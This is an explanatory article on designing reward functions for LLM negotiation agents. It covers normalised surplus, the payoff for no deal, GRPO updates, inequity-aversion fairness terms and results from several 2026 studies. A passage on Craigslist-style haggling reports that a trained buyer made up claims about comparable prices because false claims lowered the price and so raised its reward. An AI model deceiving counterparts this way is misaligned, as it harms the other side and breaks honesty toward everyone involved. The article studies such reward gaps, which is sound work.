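# Designing Rewards for Negotiation Agents: Financial Gain, Fairness and Risk

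## Negotiation agents, their principals and their rewards

An automated negotiator is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or an organisation, called its principal. It makes an offer to a counterpart, which may be a human or another program, and reads the reply. Then it makes a counter-offer, accepts, or walks away. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Walmart already uses automated negotiation systems to conclude binding procurement contracts, and tools on Facebook Marketplace handle several price inquiries at once and draft offers for the user. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, call such a program a delegate, which holds someone else's preferences and can commit that person to a deal.

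Many researchers now train these programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that rates the results. Training makes the program better at obtaining high rewards, whether or not they reflect what the principal wanted, so most of the design problem is choosing the reward.

### From bids to prose with an action attached

Before language models, negotiating programs exchanged bids but no text. The long-running Automated Negotiating Agents Competition gives each program a table of what every outcome is worth and lets the programs trade offers over several issues. In 2022, Green and Plunkett trained neural networks on records of eBay's Best Offer feature, where buyers and sellers haggle by exchanging prices. Their automated buyers opened lower than human buyers, bargained longer and got better results. But these programs cannot explain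 an offer or ask why the other side refuses one.

Language models can negotiate in ordinary language, which can make it unclear whether they have made an offer. An agent that writes "I've seen these go for $70", for example, may or may not be offering that price. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, call this the measurement problem. Unless a computer can identify the binding price, it cannot work out what each side gained or calculate the reward. They therefore give the agent one command for sending messages and others for making, accepting or rejecting offers, and only the offer commands determine the outcome.

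In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each turn consists of reasoning hidden from the counterpart, a line of dialogue, and one binding move (buy, sell, deal, reject or quit). In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), agents write two or three sentences of prose followed by a machine-readable COUNTER or ACCEPT, and a ledger records every contract term that either side has named. In one of the paper's simulated car sales, the buyer offered $40,000 for a sedan with a premium interior, and the trained seller thanked the buyer warmly and asked for an annual service plan and accessories on top. The warmth may have helped to persuade the buyer, but the score depended only on the final ledger.

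### A $100 budget and a $60 cost

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a principal, who gives the buying agent a budget of that amount, and the item costs the seller $60. If the buyer has no other seller to turn to, the buyer's reservation price, the worst price the buyer should accept, is $100. The seller's is $60. Both sides prefer any price in between to no deal, so the bargaining range runs from $60 to $100, leaving $40 to divide. At a price of $75, the buyer's surplus, the gain compared with the reservation price, is $25 and the seller's is $15. In general, if the buyer's reservation price is *b*, the seller's is *s* and the price is *p*, the buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), here 62.5%, and the seller gets the rest.

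If another shop sells the same item for $90, the buyer has an outside option, which is the best thing the buyer can do without a deal (called the BATNA in negotiation theory, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The budget stays the same, but the reservation price drops to $90 and the range shrinks to $30. A deal at $75 now yields a surplus of $15 instead of $25, since the buyer could have bought the item elsewhere for $90. An agent given only the budget would accept $95 and count it as a $5 gain, even though its principal would be overpaying by $5.

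The range can also be empty. If the seller's cost is $110 and the buyer has $100, the right result is no deal, and an agent that always closes will do harm. Bergemann and colleagues designed about 35% of their scenarios to have no price acceptable to both sides. Neither side sees the other's limit, so an agent has to find out by bargaining whether a deal is possible, and even good negotiators will miss some deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, when limits are private and nobody subsidises the trade, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between self-interested parties.

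A deal is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for the other. When price is the only issue, every price from $60 to $100 is Pareto-efficient, because each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine how the two should split the $40.

Efficiency matters more once a contract has several terms. Suppose fast delivery is worth an extra $10 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra $4. A deal at $75 with slow delivery is inefficient, because fast delivery at $82 would raise the buyer's surplus from $25 to $28 and the seller's from $15 to $18. Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling. Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts have seven to ten terms for this reason, and each side has private weights on them.

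### How training changes the agent

A language model can bargain from written instructions alone, but it often does so badly. Liu and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model with no negotiation training, playing the buyer, opened with offers very close to its budget. A buyer with a $100 budget might open at $98, leaving almost nothing to gain. Hua and colleagues report that friendly frontier models may disclose a principal's private information unprompted and concede as soon as the other side resists. They attribute this to the earlier training that made the models agreeable assistants.

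Not every model needs special training to haggle well. In one of Hua and colleagues' price-haggling tests, GPT-5.5 captured 98.5% of the available surplus without it, while their small model captured 17.4% before training and 83.8% after. The case for training is stronger for a firm that wants a cheap agent for routine purchases.

Reinforcement learning runs in episodes, and here an episode is one whole negotiation. The agent follows its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to say, offer, accept or refuse, until the two sides agree or stop. Then a program computes the reward, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. Several of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs the same scenario several times and compares the results. Bergemann and colleagues used eight runs per scenario, but four will show the idea. Let the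 reward be the buyer's surplus in dollars:

| Result for the $100 buyer | Reward | Compared with the average of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $70 | 30 | +15 |
| Deal at $80 | 20 | +5 |
| Deal at $90 | 10 | −5 |
| No deal | 0 | −15 |

The algorithm divides the last column by the spread of the rewards (about 11.2), then makes the agent's words in the first two negotiations more likely and those in the last two less likely. Training makes the words that led to the $90 deal less likely even though the deal gained the principal $10, because the agent did better in other negotiations in the group. Every word in a negotiation gets the same credit, so a clumsy remark on the way to a $70 deal also becomes a little more likely. It takes many repetitions to separate the remarks that help from those that happened to occur in successful negotiations.

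Tabacof and Joglekar decided against rewarding the agent turn by turn, for example for each dollar the seller comes down. That would require a judge or a rule about what a good concession looks like, which would put the designer's own idea of strategy into the policy that was supposed to discover one. Hua and colleagues also give a single numerical reward at the end.

Training a negotiation agent against a copy of itself, known as self-play, is convenient, but if both copies keep learning, they can develop habits that work only against each other. For this reason, Bergemann and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. They used self-play by another model only to produce example negotiations for the agent to imitate beforehand. Liu and colleagues also used a fixed opponent, a seller, and their software intercepted any offer it made below its own cost so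 that the buyer could not learn to profit from such mistakes. However, an agent trained against a fixed opponent may learn that opponent's quirks instead of how to negotiate.

### Utility, reward and metric

People who discuss these systems easily confuse three numbers. The principal's utility is how much an outcome is worth to the principal. The reward is the number the agent receives during training. A metric is what researchers calculate afterwards to judge the agent.

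Bergemann and colleagues write out all three, and the $100 buyer shows how far apart they can lie. Their reward gives up to half a point each for well-formed messages, for commands that run without error, and for consistent conduct (an agent loses credit if it accepts a worse offer than one it turned down earlier). It adds the agent's share of the surplus, from 0 to 1. If the agent's conduct is flawless, the numbers come out like this:

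| Outcome | Principal's utility | Training reward | Evaluation metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $75 | $25 | 2.125 | A deal, with 62.5% of the surplus |
| No deal | $0 | 1.5 | Lowers the deal rate |
| Deal at $105 | Minus infinity by their definition; a $5 loss in money | 1.5 | A deal, and also a violation of the buyer's limit |

The agent gets the same reward for overpaying as for walking away, so training gives it no reason to prefer walking away. The principal would care a great deal about the difference, and the violation metric captures it. Bergemann and colleagues identify this gap and recommend an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

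Designers sometimes make the reward differ from utility on purpose. In their multi-issue games, Hua and colleagues pass the agent's utility through an S-shaped curve. The curve preserves the ranking of outcomes within a scenario but is steepest around a fair and efficient reference deal for that scenario, so training distinguishes most sharply between mediocre and good deals. Tabacof and Joglekar subtract up to 0.05 from the reward for garbled turns and up to another 0.05 for prolonging the talks. These deductions help training but matter little to the principal, and the evaluation score omits them.

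Metrics can also mislead. Suppose one agent closes ten deals out of ten at $80, and another closes four out of ten at $65. The second agent averages a higher surplus per deal, $35 against $20, but only $14 per negotiation, against the first agent's $20. This is why Tabacof and Joglekar include failed negotiations in their main score, at −0.3 each, instead of averaging over successes. The deal rate has the opposite fault of ignoring the terms, so an agent can reach 100% by accepting any offer. Hua and colleagues make a similar point about calendar agents, which can complete the task by booking a meeting in any free slot, even at the hour the principal likes least.

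### Why one number, and why not just money

A negotiation has many consequences, but a training step can only make the agent's behaviour more or less likely. Suppose the $100 buyer's agent gets the item for $70 in one run but leaves the seller insulted, and in another pays $78 to a seller who would gladly deal again. The first result is better on price and the second on goodwill, so somebody must decide how many dollars the goodwill is worth before training can proceed. A rule that turns several objectives into one number is called a scalarisation. Leaving goodwill out of the rule sets its value at zero.

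Principals care about how their agents negotiate, and their preferences differ. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. One participant wanted to be thought "nice and not a haggler" because the other side would be coworkers. Another told the agent to negotiate hard and lowball at first. Saving $5 by haggling might please the second participant but embarrass the first.

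That experiment showed another mismatch between price and satisfaction. Agents running on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than agents on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and as buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two sets of deals as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku got them. Perhaps they valued something other than price. Anthropic interprets the results to mean that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. If so, it would be unsafe to reward agents for satisfaction alone.

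A designer also has to find out what the principal wants, which is hard. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a chat of about five minutes, and an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, adds that half of the 201 participants' agents were instructed to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing the reward during training could have a much larger effect than changing the instructions.

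Companies that build negotiation agents have to decide how hard the agents should press. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Realtid's summary of a Financial Times report describes one idea under study, a document in which the user approves the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

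Average financial gain also leaves out certainty. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer and the seller offers it for $85 now. The agent estimates that holding out has a 50% chance of lowering the price to $70 and a 50% chance of losing the deal. Either way, the buyer's average surplus is $15. If the reward equals dollars saved, the two options earn the same average reward, but a principal who needs the item by Friday would prefer the certain deal.

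A designer can sensibly start with the financial term and the value of ending without a deal, since everything else trades off against those. The designer then adds a fairness term, if the principal has some inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs), and a risk term, such as one based on conditional value at risk (the average over the worst cases). The remaining steps are to weight the terms, train the agent, and test it for drift, which is the loss a principal suffers because the agent's training reward differed from the principal's own utility.

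## Writing the financial term and setting the value of no deal

The simplest financial term is the dollars the agent saves or earns. But dollars are an awkward training signal for an agent that bargains over many kinds of goods, because a poor deal on a $470 Christmas tree can save more than an excellent one on a bottle of cologne. Researchers therefore usually divide the agent's gain by some measure of how much was available. Both the choice of measure and the reward the agent receives when talks fail affect what it learns.

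### Normalised surplus

When a buying agent closes a deal, Liu and colleagues calculate its reward as

reward = (*B* − *p*) / |*B* − *s*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *p* is the price and *s* is the seller's cost. They then clip the result, which means that anything below −1 counts as −1 and anything above 1 counts as 1. This is the buyer's share of the surplus, with the budget standing in for the reservation price. If the $100 buyer faces a seller with a cost of $60, the divisor is 40, so a price of $60 earns 1 and paying the whole budget earns 0. Ending without a deal also earns 0. If the agent offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the software stops the negotiation and gives it −1. Bergemann and colleagues' reward lacked a penalty of this kind.

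The vertical bars matter when the seller's cost is above the budget. With a budget of $100 and a cost of $110, they make the divisor 10 instead of −10, so that overpaying gives a negative score. Liu and colleagues describe this as a graded penalty between −1 and 0, but with their seller it is always −1. The seller never goes below its cost, so the lowest possible price is $110, which already scores −1, and a $150 deal is clipped to the same score. This doesn't affect an agent that has learned to avoid all such deals.

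The fixed seller was a copy of the 30-billion-parameter model that the buyer started from. Liu and colleagues trained the buyer on 802 Amazon products and kept another 128 for testing. Each training iteration covered 64 products, with eight negotiations per product and at most six rounds per negotiation.

The buyer improved unevenly. In the first 12 iterations it learned to open with much lower offers, and its reward rose. By iteration 20 it was opening so low that sellers often walked away, and its deal rate reached its lowest point. The average reward stalled because a few excellent deals offset the many negotiations that earned zero. A buyer that captures 80% of the surplus in half its negotiations averages 0.4, the same as one that captures 50% in four out of five. Over the next ten iterations the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. From iteration 30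 to 60 the opening offers fell again, but the deal rate stayed near 90%.

Liu and colleagues credit the last stage to better persuasion. The buyer may also have learned how far this particular seller would bend, and the training curves can't separate the two explanations. On the 128 test products, against the same seller, the results were:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus per deal | Offers over budget |
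|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| Same model, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.0% |

One test item was a cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model offered $50 and, after a counter-offer of $60, raised its offer straight to $56. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the cologne for $30, earning a reward of 0.79.

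Liu and colleagues also tested the trained buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced before. They report a reward of 0.408, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. They also report 0.408 as the average share per deal, but the reward should be lower than that because only 75% of the negotiations ended in a deal. If 0.408 is the share per deal, the reward was about 0.31, and the same correction lowers GPT-5.4's reward to about 0.17. The trained buyer earns a higher reward either way, but it failed to reach a deal in 25% of these negotiations, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4.

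### The no-deal payoff as an acceptance threshold

In this formula, a reward of zero for no deal means that the principal is exactly as well off walking away as paying the whole budget. That is true only if the principal has no better alternative.

Suppose the seller makes a final offer at price *p*, and the reward for no deal is *d*. An agent that maximises its reward accepts if (*B* − *p*)/(*B* − *s*) is greater than *d*, which is the same as

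*p* < *B* − *d*(*B* − *s*)

If another shop sells the item for $90, as before, the $100 buyer's agent with *d* at 0 still accepts a final offer of $95, because 0.125 is more than nothing. Other values of *d* move the limit:

| Reward for no deal | The agent gains by accepting any price below | Effect on the principal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | $112 | May overpay by up to $22 and exceed the budget |
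| 0 | $100 | May overpay by up to $10 |
| 0.25 | $90 | Gets every deal that beats the other shop, and no others |
| 0.5 | $80 | Misses useful deals between $80 and $90 |

The first row applies only if no separate rule stops the agent from exceeding its budget. A penalty like the one Liu and colleagues use would lower the limit to $100, but it would not stop the agent from overpaying between $90 and $100.

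The right value here is 0.25, because buying elsewhere gives the principal a surplus of $10, which is a quarter of $40. This holds only if the seller's cost is $60; if it were $80, the right value would be 10/20, or 0.5. A designer can avoid this problem by using the reservation price of $90 in the formula instead of the budget and leaving the reward for no deal at 0. The agent then gains only from prices below $90, whatever the seller's cost. The penalty for excessive offers should also start at $90.

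The no-deal payoff also affects how hard the agent should bargain before any final offer. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between accepting $85 now and holding out for an even chance of $70 or no deal. With *d* at 0, both options have an expected score of 0.375. With *d* at 0.25, holding out averages 0.5, so the agent should refuse the $85. With *d* at −0.3, holding out averages only 0.225, so the agent should accept. A principal who can buy elsewhere for $90 has less to lose if talks fail, so the agent should take more risk.

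An experiment with calendar agents shows how an agent behaves when no deal scores the same as the worst deal. Hua and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for its principal's favourite slot among those when both people were free, and 0 for either the least favourite or no meeting. The trained agent scheduled a meeting in 74% of cases and got the best possible slot in 38%, compared with 92% and 16% for a model trained only on marketplace haggling. Declining a bad slot is sensible if the meeting is optional, but a reward of 0 for no meeting is too high if the two people have to meet before a deadline.

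Tabacof and Joglekar set the payoff low on purpose. Their selling agent's reward is

reward = (*u* after a deal, or −0.3 without one) − 0.05*f* − 0.05*l*

*u* is the seller's own utility, rescaled so that its worst possible contract is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. *f* is the fraction of the seller's turns that the software could not read, and *l* rises from 0 to 1 over the last three of the twelve rounds. The two deductions never total more than 0.1, so even the worst contract beats no deal. Tabacof and Joglekar state that their seller has no outside option. A firm with other customers would need a different value for no deal, because this agent would accept contracts that the firm should refuse.

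Four sizes of the Gemma 4 model were trained, and each was tested on the same 1,152 negotiations against two buyers not used in training. The score in the table is the reward without the two small deductions. The learning rate controls how far each training update moves the model.

| Model size (effective parameters) | Score before training | Gain at the standard learning rate | Score after training at triple the rate |
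|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

At the standard learning rate, the gains grow with model size, but Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones. The small models did better at the higher learning rate, so a designer who tried only the standard rate might have wrongly concluded that the smallest model couldn't learn to negotiate. On used-car sales, which they left out of training, most of the gains were too small to detect.

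The flat result for the smallest model depends on the value assigned to no deal. Training raised its utility per deal from 0.469 to 0.496 but lowered its deal rate from 93.9% to 90.9%. When each failed negotiation counts as −0.3, these changes almost cancel. If failures had counted as 0, the same negotiations would have shown a gain of about 0.010. The gain would have been larger for a firm with good alternatives, because its value for no deal would be above 0.

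Much of the larger models' gain came from the buyer. On negotiations that closed both before and after training, the buyers' losses at the standard rate equaled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter model. At triple the rate, these figures fell to 55% and 48%, and the two sides' combined utility rose. The reward counts only the seller's utility, so it doesn't distinguish between taking value from the buyer and finding a better contract for both.

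Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score over two buyers rose by 0.050, but the gain came entirely from GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the GPT models it had trained against. Its score rose by 0.112 against that buyer and changed by −0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agent had learned to refuse concessions, a strategy that had worked against the training buyers. In failed negotiations it repeated much the same refusal on all twelve of its turns. It also left fragments of its command code in 91.6% of its messages. The average over both buyers hid the problem, which is one reason to test agents against unfamiliar opponents.

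### When normalising changes the best offer

Dividing by the available surplus can also change which offer is best. Suppose the $100 buyer can't buy elsewhere and can make one final offer. The seller's cost is equally likely to be $60 or $90, and the buyer doesn't know which. The seller accepts any price that covers its cost.

| Final offer | Average saving | Normalised reward if cost is $60 | Normalised reward if cost is $90 | Average normalised reward |
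|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | 1 | 0 (no deal) | 0.5 |
| $90 | $10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |

Offering $60 saves twice as much on average as offering $90, but the normalised reward is higher for $90. When the cost is $90, only $10 is available, and capturing all of it earns as much reward as capturing all $40 when the cost is $60. The agent therefore offers $90, which secures a small saving but rules out the larger one.

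The problem is that the divisor depends on something the agent can't see. If the designer divided by the $100 budget instead, the two offers would average 0.2 and 0.1, which ranks them in the same order as their average dollar gains. A positive divisor that depends only on what the agent knows can't change which choice is best on average, because it is the same for every possibility the agent considers. It can still put rewards for cologne and Christmas trees on a similar scale.

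Some of the rewards in these studies pass this test. Tabacof and Joglekar scale the seller's utility by its own best and worst contracts, which follow from weights the seller can see. Liu and colleagues divide by a range that includes the seller's hidden cost, so their buyer could learn to make offers like the $90 one. They report their main results in normalised units, so it is hard to tell how many dollars this costs the buyer. A researcher measuring bargaining skill may still prefer the share of the surplus, since it doesn't depend on how generous the scenario is, but a principal paying for the item would usually prefer a reward measured in dollars.

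Switching the reward to dollars may not be enough, because GRPO subtracts each group's average reward and divides by the spread, which can bring the problem back. Suppose every run in a group faces the same seller's cost, and half the runs offer $60 and half offer $90. When the cost is $60, the offers save $40 and $10, which become +1 and −1. When the cost is $90, they save $0 and $10, which become −1 and +1. The two updates cancel, even though the savings differ by $30 in the first group and only $10 in the second. The designer can restore the preference for $60 by leaving out the division by the spread or by drawing a new seller's cost for every run within a group.

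### A reward centred on a reference deal

Hua and colleagues had another reason to adjust the scale. In a contract with several terms, a utility of 0.6 may be excellent if the two sides want opposite things and mediocre if their wishes are mostly compatible. So they centre their S-shaped curve on a reference deal for each scenario.

In the job-interview game, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms, which allow about 10,000 possible packages. The software calculates both sides' utility for each package and uses the egalitarian agreement as its reference, meaning the package that gives the worse-off side the most utility. If the possible utilities were 0.9 and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.6, it would choose the last. In two other games, about dividing household items and camping supplies, the reference is the best result the agent could get from any Pareto-efficient split in which neither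 side would prefer the other's bundle.

If *z* is the agent's own utility, from 0 to 1, and *m* is its utility in the reference deal, the reward is

reward = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)]

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). The subtraction and division only stretch the curve so that it starts at 0 and ends at 1. Hua and colleagues reward price haggling in a straight line, but the $100 buyer can show what the curve would do. An even split of the $40 gives a price of $80, so *m* is 0.5:

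| Price | Buyer's share of the surplus | Reward from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 0 |
| $90 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| $80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| $60 | 1 | 1 |

Getting the price down from $90 to $80 adds 0.33 to the reward, while getting it down from $70 to $60 adds only 0.17. Training therefore pushes the agent hardest to get past the even split. But the reward keeps rising until $60, and the agent gets no extra reward for leaving the seller better off. The seller's utility only helps set the midpoint of the curve, so this reward doesn't make the agent value fairness, even though the midpoint is egalitarian.

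The curve can also change how the agent ranks gambles. The agent prefers a certain price of $70, which earns 0.83, to an even chance of $60 or $80, which averages 0.75, although the average price is the same. Above $80 it prefers the gamble, because a certain $90 earns 0.17 while an even chance of $80 or $100 averages 0.25. A designer who adds the curve to make training easier also makes the agent cautious when it is doing well and willing to gamble when it is doing badly.

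Training helped in all three games that used the curve. The 4-billion-parameter model's score, measured as plain utility, rose from 0.479 to 0.594 in the job interview, from 0.583 to 0.656 with household items and from 0.476 to 0.503 with camping supplies. Across all six of Hua and colleagues' environments, the separately trained versions averaged 0.619, up from 0.389, level with GPT-5.1 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708. These comparisons measure the whole training method, so they don't show how much the curve contributed.

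A purely financial reward also leaves out how the agent gets its price. In haggling based on Craigslist listings, the buyer mentioned market prices or comparable items in 3.7% of its messages before training and in 29.6% after imitating example negotiations. The environment supplied no information about comparable prices, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the agent made up some of these claims. The buyer's reward depended only on the final price, so a false claim that lowered the price increased the reward.

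### Rival buyers as an outside option

So far the designer has had to put a number on the outside option. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the alternatives to a deal with one buyer are deals with the others. A selling agent has one item and three buyers, each of whom sees only its own conversation with the seller. The agent can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it can't bargain fully with everyone. One buyer has a budget of 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. All three open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first offers reveal little about their budgets.

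If the deal price is *p*, the seller's cost is *s* and the list price is *L*, the agent's reward is (*p* − *s*)/(*L* − *s*), capped at 1. The agent gets 0 for no sale and −1 for offering to sell below cost or breaking other instructions. The divisor uses no hidden information, since the agent can see both its cost and the list price. However, the richest buyer can pay up to 15% more than the list price, and the cap means the agent gets no extra reward for securing that higher price.

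When this agent turns down one buyer, it may still sell to another. Suppose an item costs $18.75 and lists at $34.99, and the current buyer offers $24, worth a reward of 0.32. If the agent has a 50% chance of selling to someone else for $32.50, worth 0.85, and otherwise sells nothing, refusing is worth about 0.42, so it should refuse. If it has only one message left and a 20% chance of the better sale, refusing is worth 0.17, so it should accept. The designer doesn't have to calculate these values, because the agent can learn them from experience.

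In the first 12 training steps, the agent mainly stopped selling below cost. Up to about step 30, it closed more deals, but at prices near cost and often with whichever buyer was closest to agreeing. After that it began to test several buyers before settling on one, and by step 60 about 97% of its deals were with the richest buyer. In a test with a stroller caddy at the prices above, the untrained model spoke to one buyer and sold it for $19, while the trained agent contacted all three and sold it for $32.50.

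On the test products, the trained agent averaged 0.580 and made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted more buyers on average, but it averaged only 0.123 and made 38.2% of its deals with the richest buyer. The gap narrowed in a test with five buyers, random budgets and unrestricted opening offers, where the trained agent averaged 0.540 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.400. However, the trained agent closed only 70.7% of its negotiations in that test, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5.1.

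That comparison depends on scoring an unsold item as zero, which assumes the firm loses nothing by keeping it. If each unsold item cost the firm more than about 0.57 on this scale (about $9 for the stroller caddy), perhaps because the stock spoils, GPT-5.1's record would be better. If the firm could sell leftover stock for more than its cost, zero would be too low. Rival buyers give the principal alternatives during a negotiation, but the designer still has to find out what the principal can do if they all refuse.

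### Asking the principal for the outside option

In all these experiments, the software supplied each side's limits, but a deployed agent has to get them from its principal. If the agent asks for the most the principal would pay, the principal may just give their budget of $100, even if they could buy elsewhere for $90. It is better to ask what the principal will do if this seller refuses, and work out the reservation price from the answer.

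The reservation price depends on more than the alternative's listed price. If the other shop charges $4 for delivery, and the principal would pay $3 to avoid the longer wait, the reservation price is $97. If delivery is free and equally fast, but there is only an 80% chance that the shop still has the item, and the principal would otherwise go without, the alternative is worth $8 on average instead of $10. For a principal who cares only about the average, the reservation price is then $92. A firm can get similar figures from current supplier quotes and the cost of running out of stock.

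The agent can check the result by offering the principal a concrete choice, such as paying $95 here or going to the other shop. This is worth doing because short interviews can be unreliable, as they were in Anthropic's book-trading experiment. An agent with web access could also look up the other shop's price, which is easier to verify than someone's taste in books. If the principal can only narrow the reservation price to between $85 and $95, the agent can accept offers below $85, refuse offers above $95 and ask about those in between.

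The agent should receive the reservation price as an input to each negotiation, since alternatives change much more often than anyone retrains a model. Training must then include many different outside options, and the reward in each case must be calculated from that case's option. If every buyer in training who valued the item at $100 also had a reservation price of $100, nothing in training would teach the agent to act on a lower one. Some training cases should also have an outside option so good that the right result is to walk away.

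An agent that knows this number may reveal it. In Hua and colleagues' marketplace test, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages disclosed its reservation price or said that it had a budget limit. Training on the buyer's surplus almost eliminated these disclosures. The program that carries out the agent's commands can also block any purchase above the limit, whatever the agent has written to the seller. That program needs current information too. If the other shop cuts its price to $80 during the talks, a limit of $90 would still let the agent overpay by up to $10.

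## Writing the fairness term

The rewards described so far depend only on what the principal gains. A buyer trained on one of them would pay only $61, if it could, for the item that costs the seller $60. Some principals would object to that, and the right correction depends on why.

### Why the principal wants fairness

Some principals, like the participant in Anthropic's market who didn't want to haggle with coworkers, value an even deal for its own sake, so fairness is part of their utility. The designer can estimate how much it is worth to them by asking, for example, whether they would pay $5 more so that the seller didn't leave with almost nothing. If so, an agent that pays the extra $5 has served its principal well.

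Other principals want fair offers only because unfair ones get rejected. People often turn down money when they think the split is insulting. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) reports that across many experiments, proposers offered 40% on average and the other player rejected 16% of offers. An agent rewarded only for money would learn to make decent offers if its training counterparts refused bad ones as often as people do, so this principal needs realistic counterparts more than a fairness term. If the designer adds a term anyway, they should judge it by whether the agent earns more money with it.

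A principal may also have to obey a limit set by law or company policy, such as a rule that small suppliers must keep a margin of at least 10%. A term in the reward is a poor way to express such a rule, because the agent can offset the penalty for breaking it by saving enough money. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training signals alone can't reliably secure fairness, so a separate mechanism should enforce the limits while the agent is in use. It cites mixed results from earlier training methods. Rewarding an agent's own score made outcomes lopsided in one study, while a different training curriculum brought them close to even in another. These results are a good reason to check every offer with a separate program. However, the program can only enforce limits it can calculate, so it needs to know a supplier's costs to protect that supplier's margin.

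### Inequity aversion

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal payoffs. If *x* is a person's own payoff and *y* is the other party's, the person's utility is

*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The fairness term subtracts *a* from the agent's reward for each dollar it is behind and *b* for each dollar it is ahead. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead, so *a* is normally at least as large as *b*. Fehr and Schmidt keep *b* between 0 and 1, because if *b* were above 1, a person who was ahead would throw away money to narrow the gap.

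Suppose the $100 buyer has no other seller to turn to, so that *x* is its share of the $40 surplus and *y* is 40 − *x*. When the buyer is ahead, the formula becomes

*U* = (1 − 2*b*)*x* + 40*b*

If *b* is below 0.5, utility still rises with *x*, and the agent's favourite outcome is to take all $40. If *b* is above 0.5, utility falls as the buyer pulls ahead, and the agent prefers an equal split. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent between every price from $60 to $80. The table uses *a* = 0.75:

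| Price | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Utility if *b* = 0.25 | Utility if *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $0 | 30 | 10 |
| $70 | $30 | $10 | 25 | 15 |
| $80 | $20 | $20 | 20 | 20 |
| $88 | $12 | $28 | 0 | 0 |
| $90 | $10 | $30 | −5 | −5 |

With *b* below 0.5, the agent would still like to pay $60, but it can become less willing to risk losing a deal because the benefit of pushing for more is smaller. Suppose the seller offers $80, and holding out will either bring the price down to $70 or end the talks. With *b* at 0, holding out is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 67% of the time. With *b* at 0.4, the $70 deal is worth 22 instead of 30, so holding out must succeed more than 91% of the time.

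When the buyer is behind, utility is (1 + 2*a*)*x* − 40*a*. No deal gives both sides a surplus of zero and a utility of zero, so the agent prefers no deal whenever

*x* < 40*a*/(1 + 2*a*)

At *a* = 0.75 this threshold is $12. The agent refuses any price above $88, although its principal would profit at any price below $100. Such refusals cost the principal money unless they lead to better offers. A designer who only wants the agent to be considerate towards sellers should set *a* to 0 and use *b* alone.

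The same threshold explains how a selfish agent can learn to make fairer offers. If every seller had an *a* of 0.75, a buyer trained only on money would learn to offer just over $72, leaving the seller slightly more than $12.

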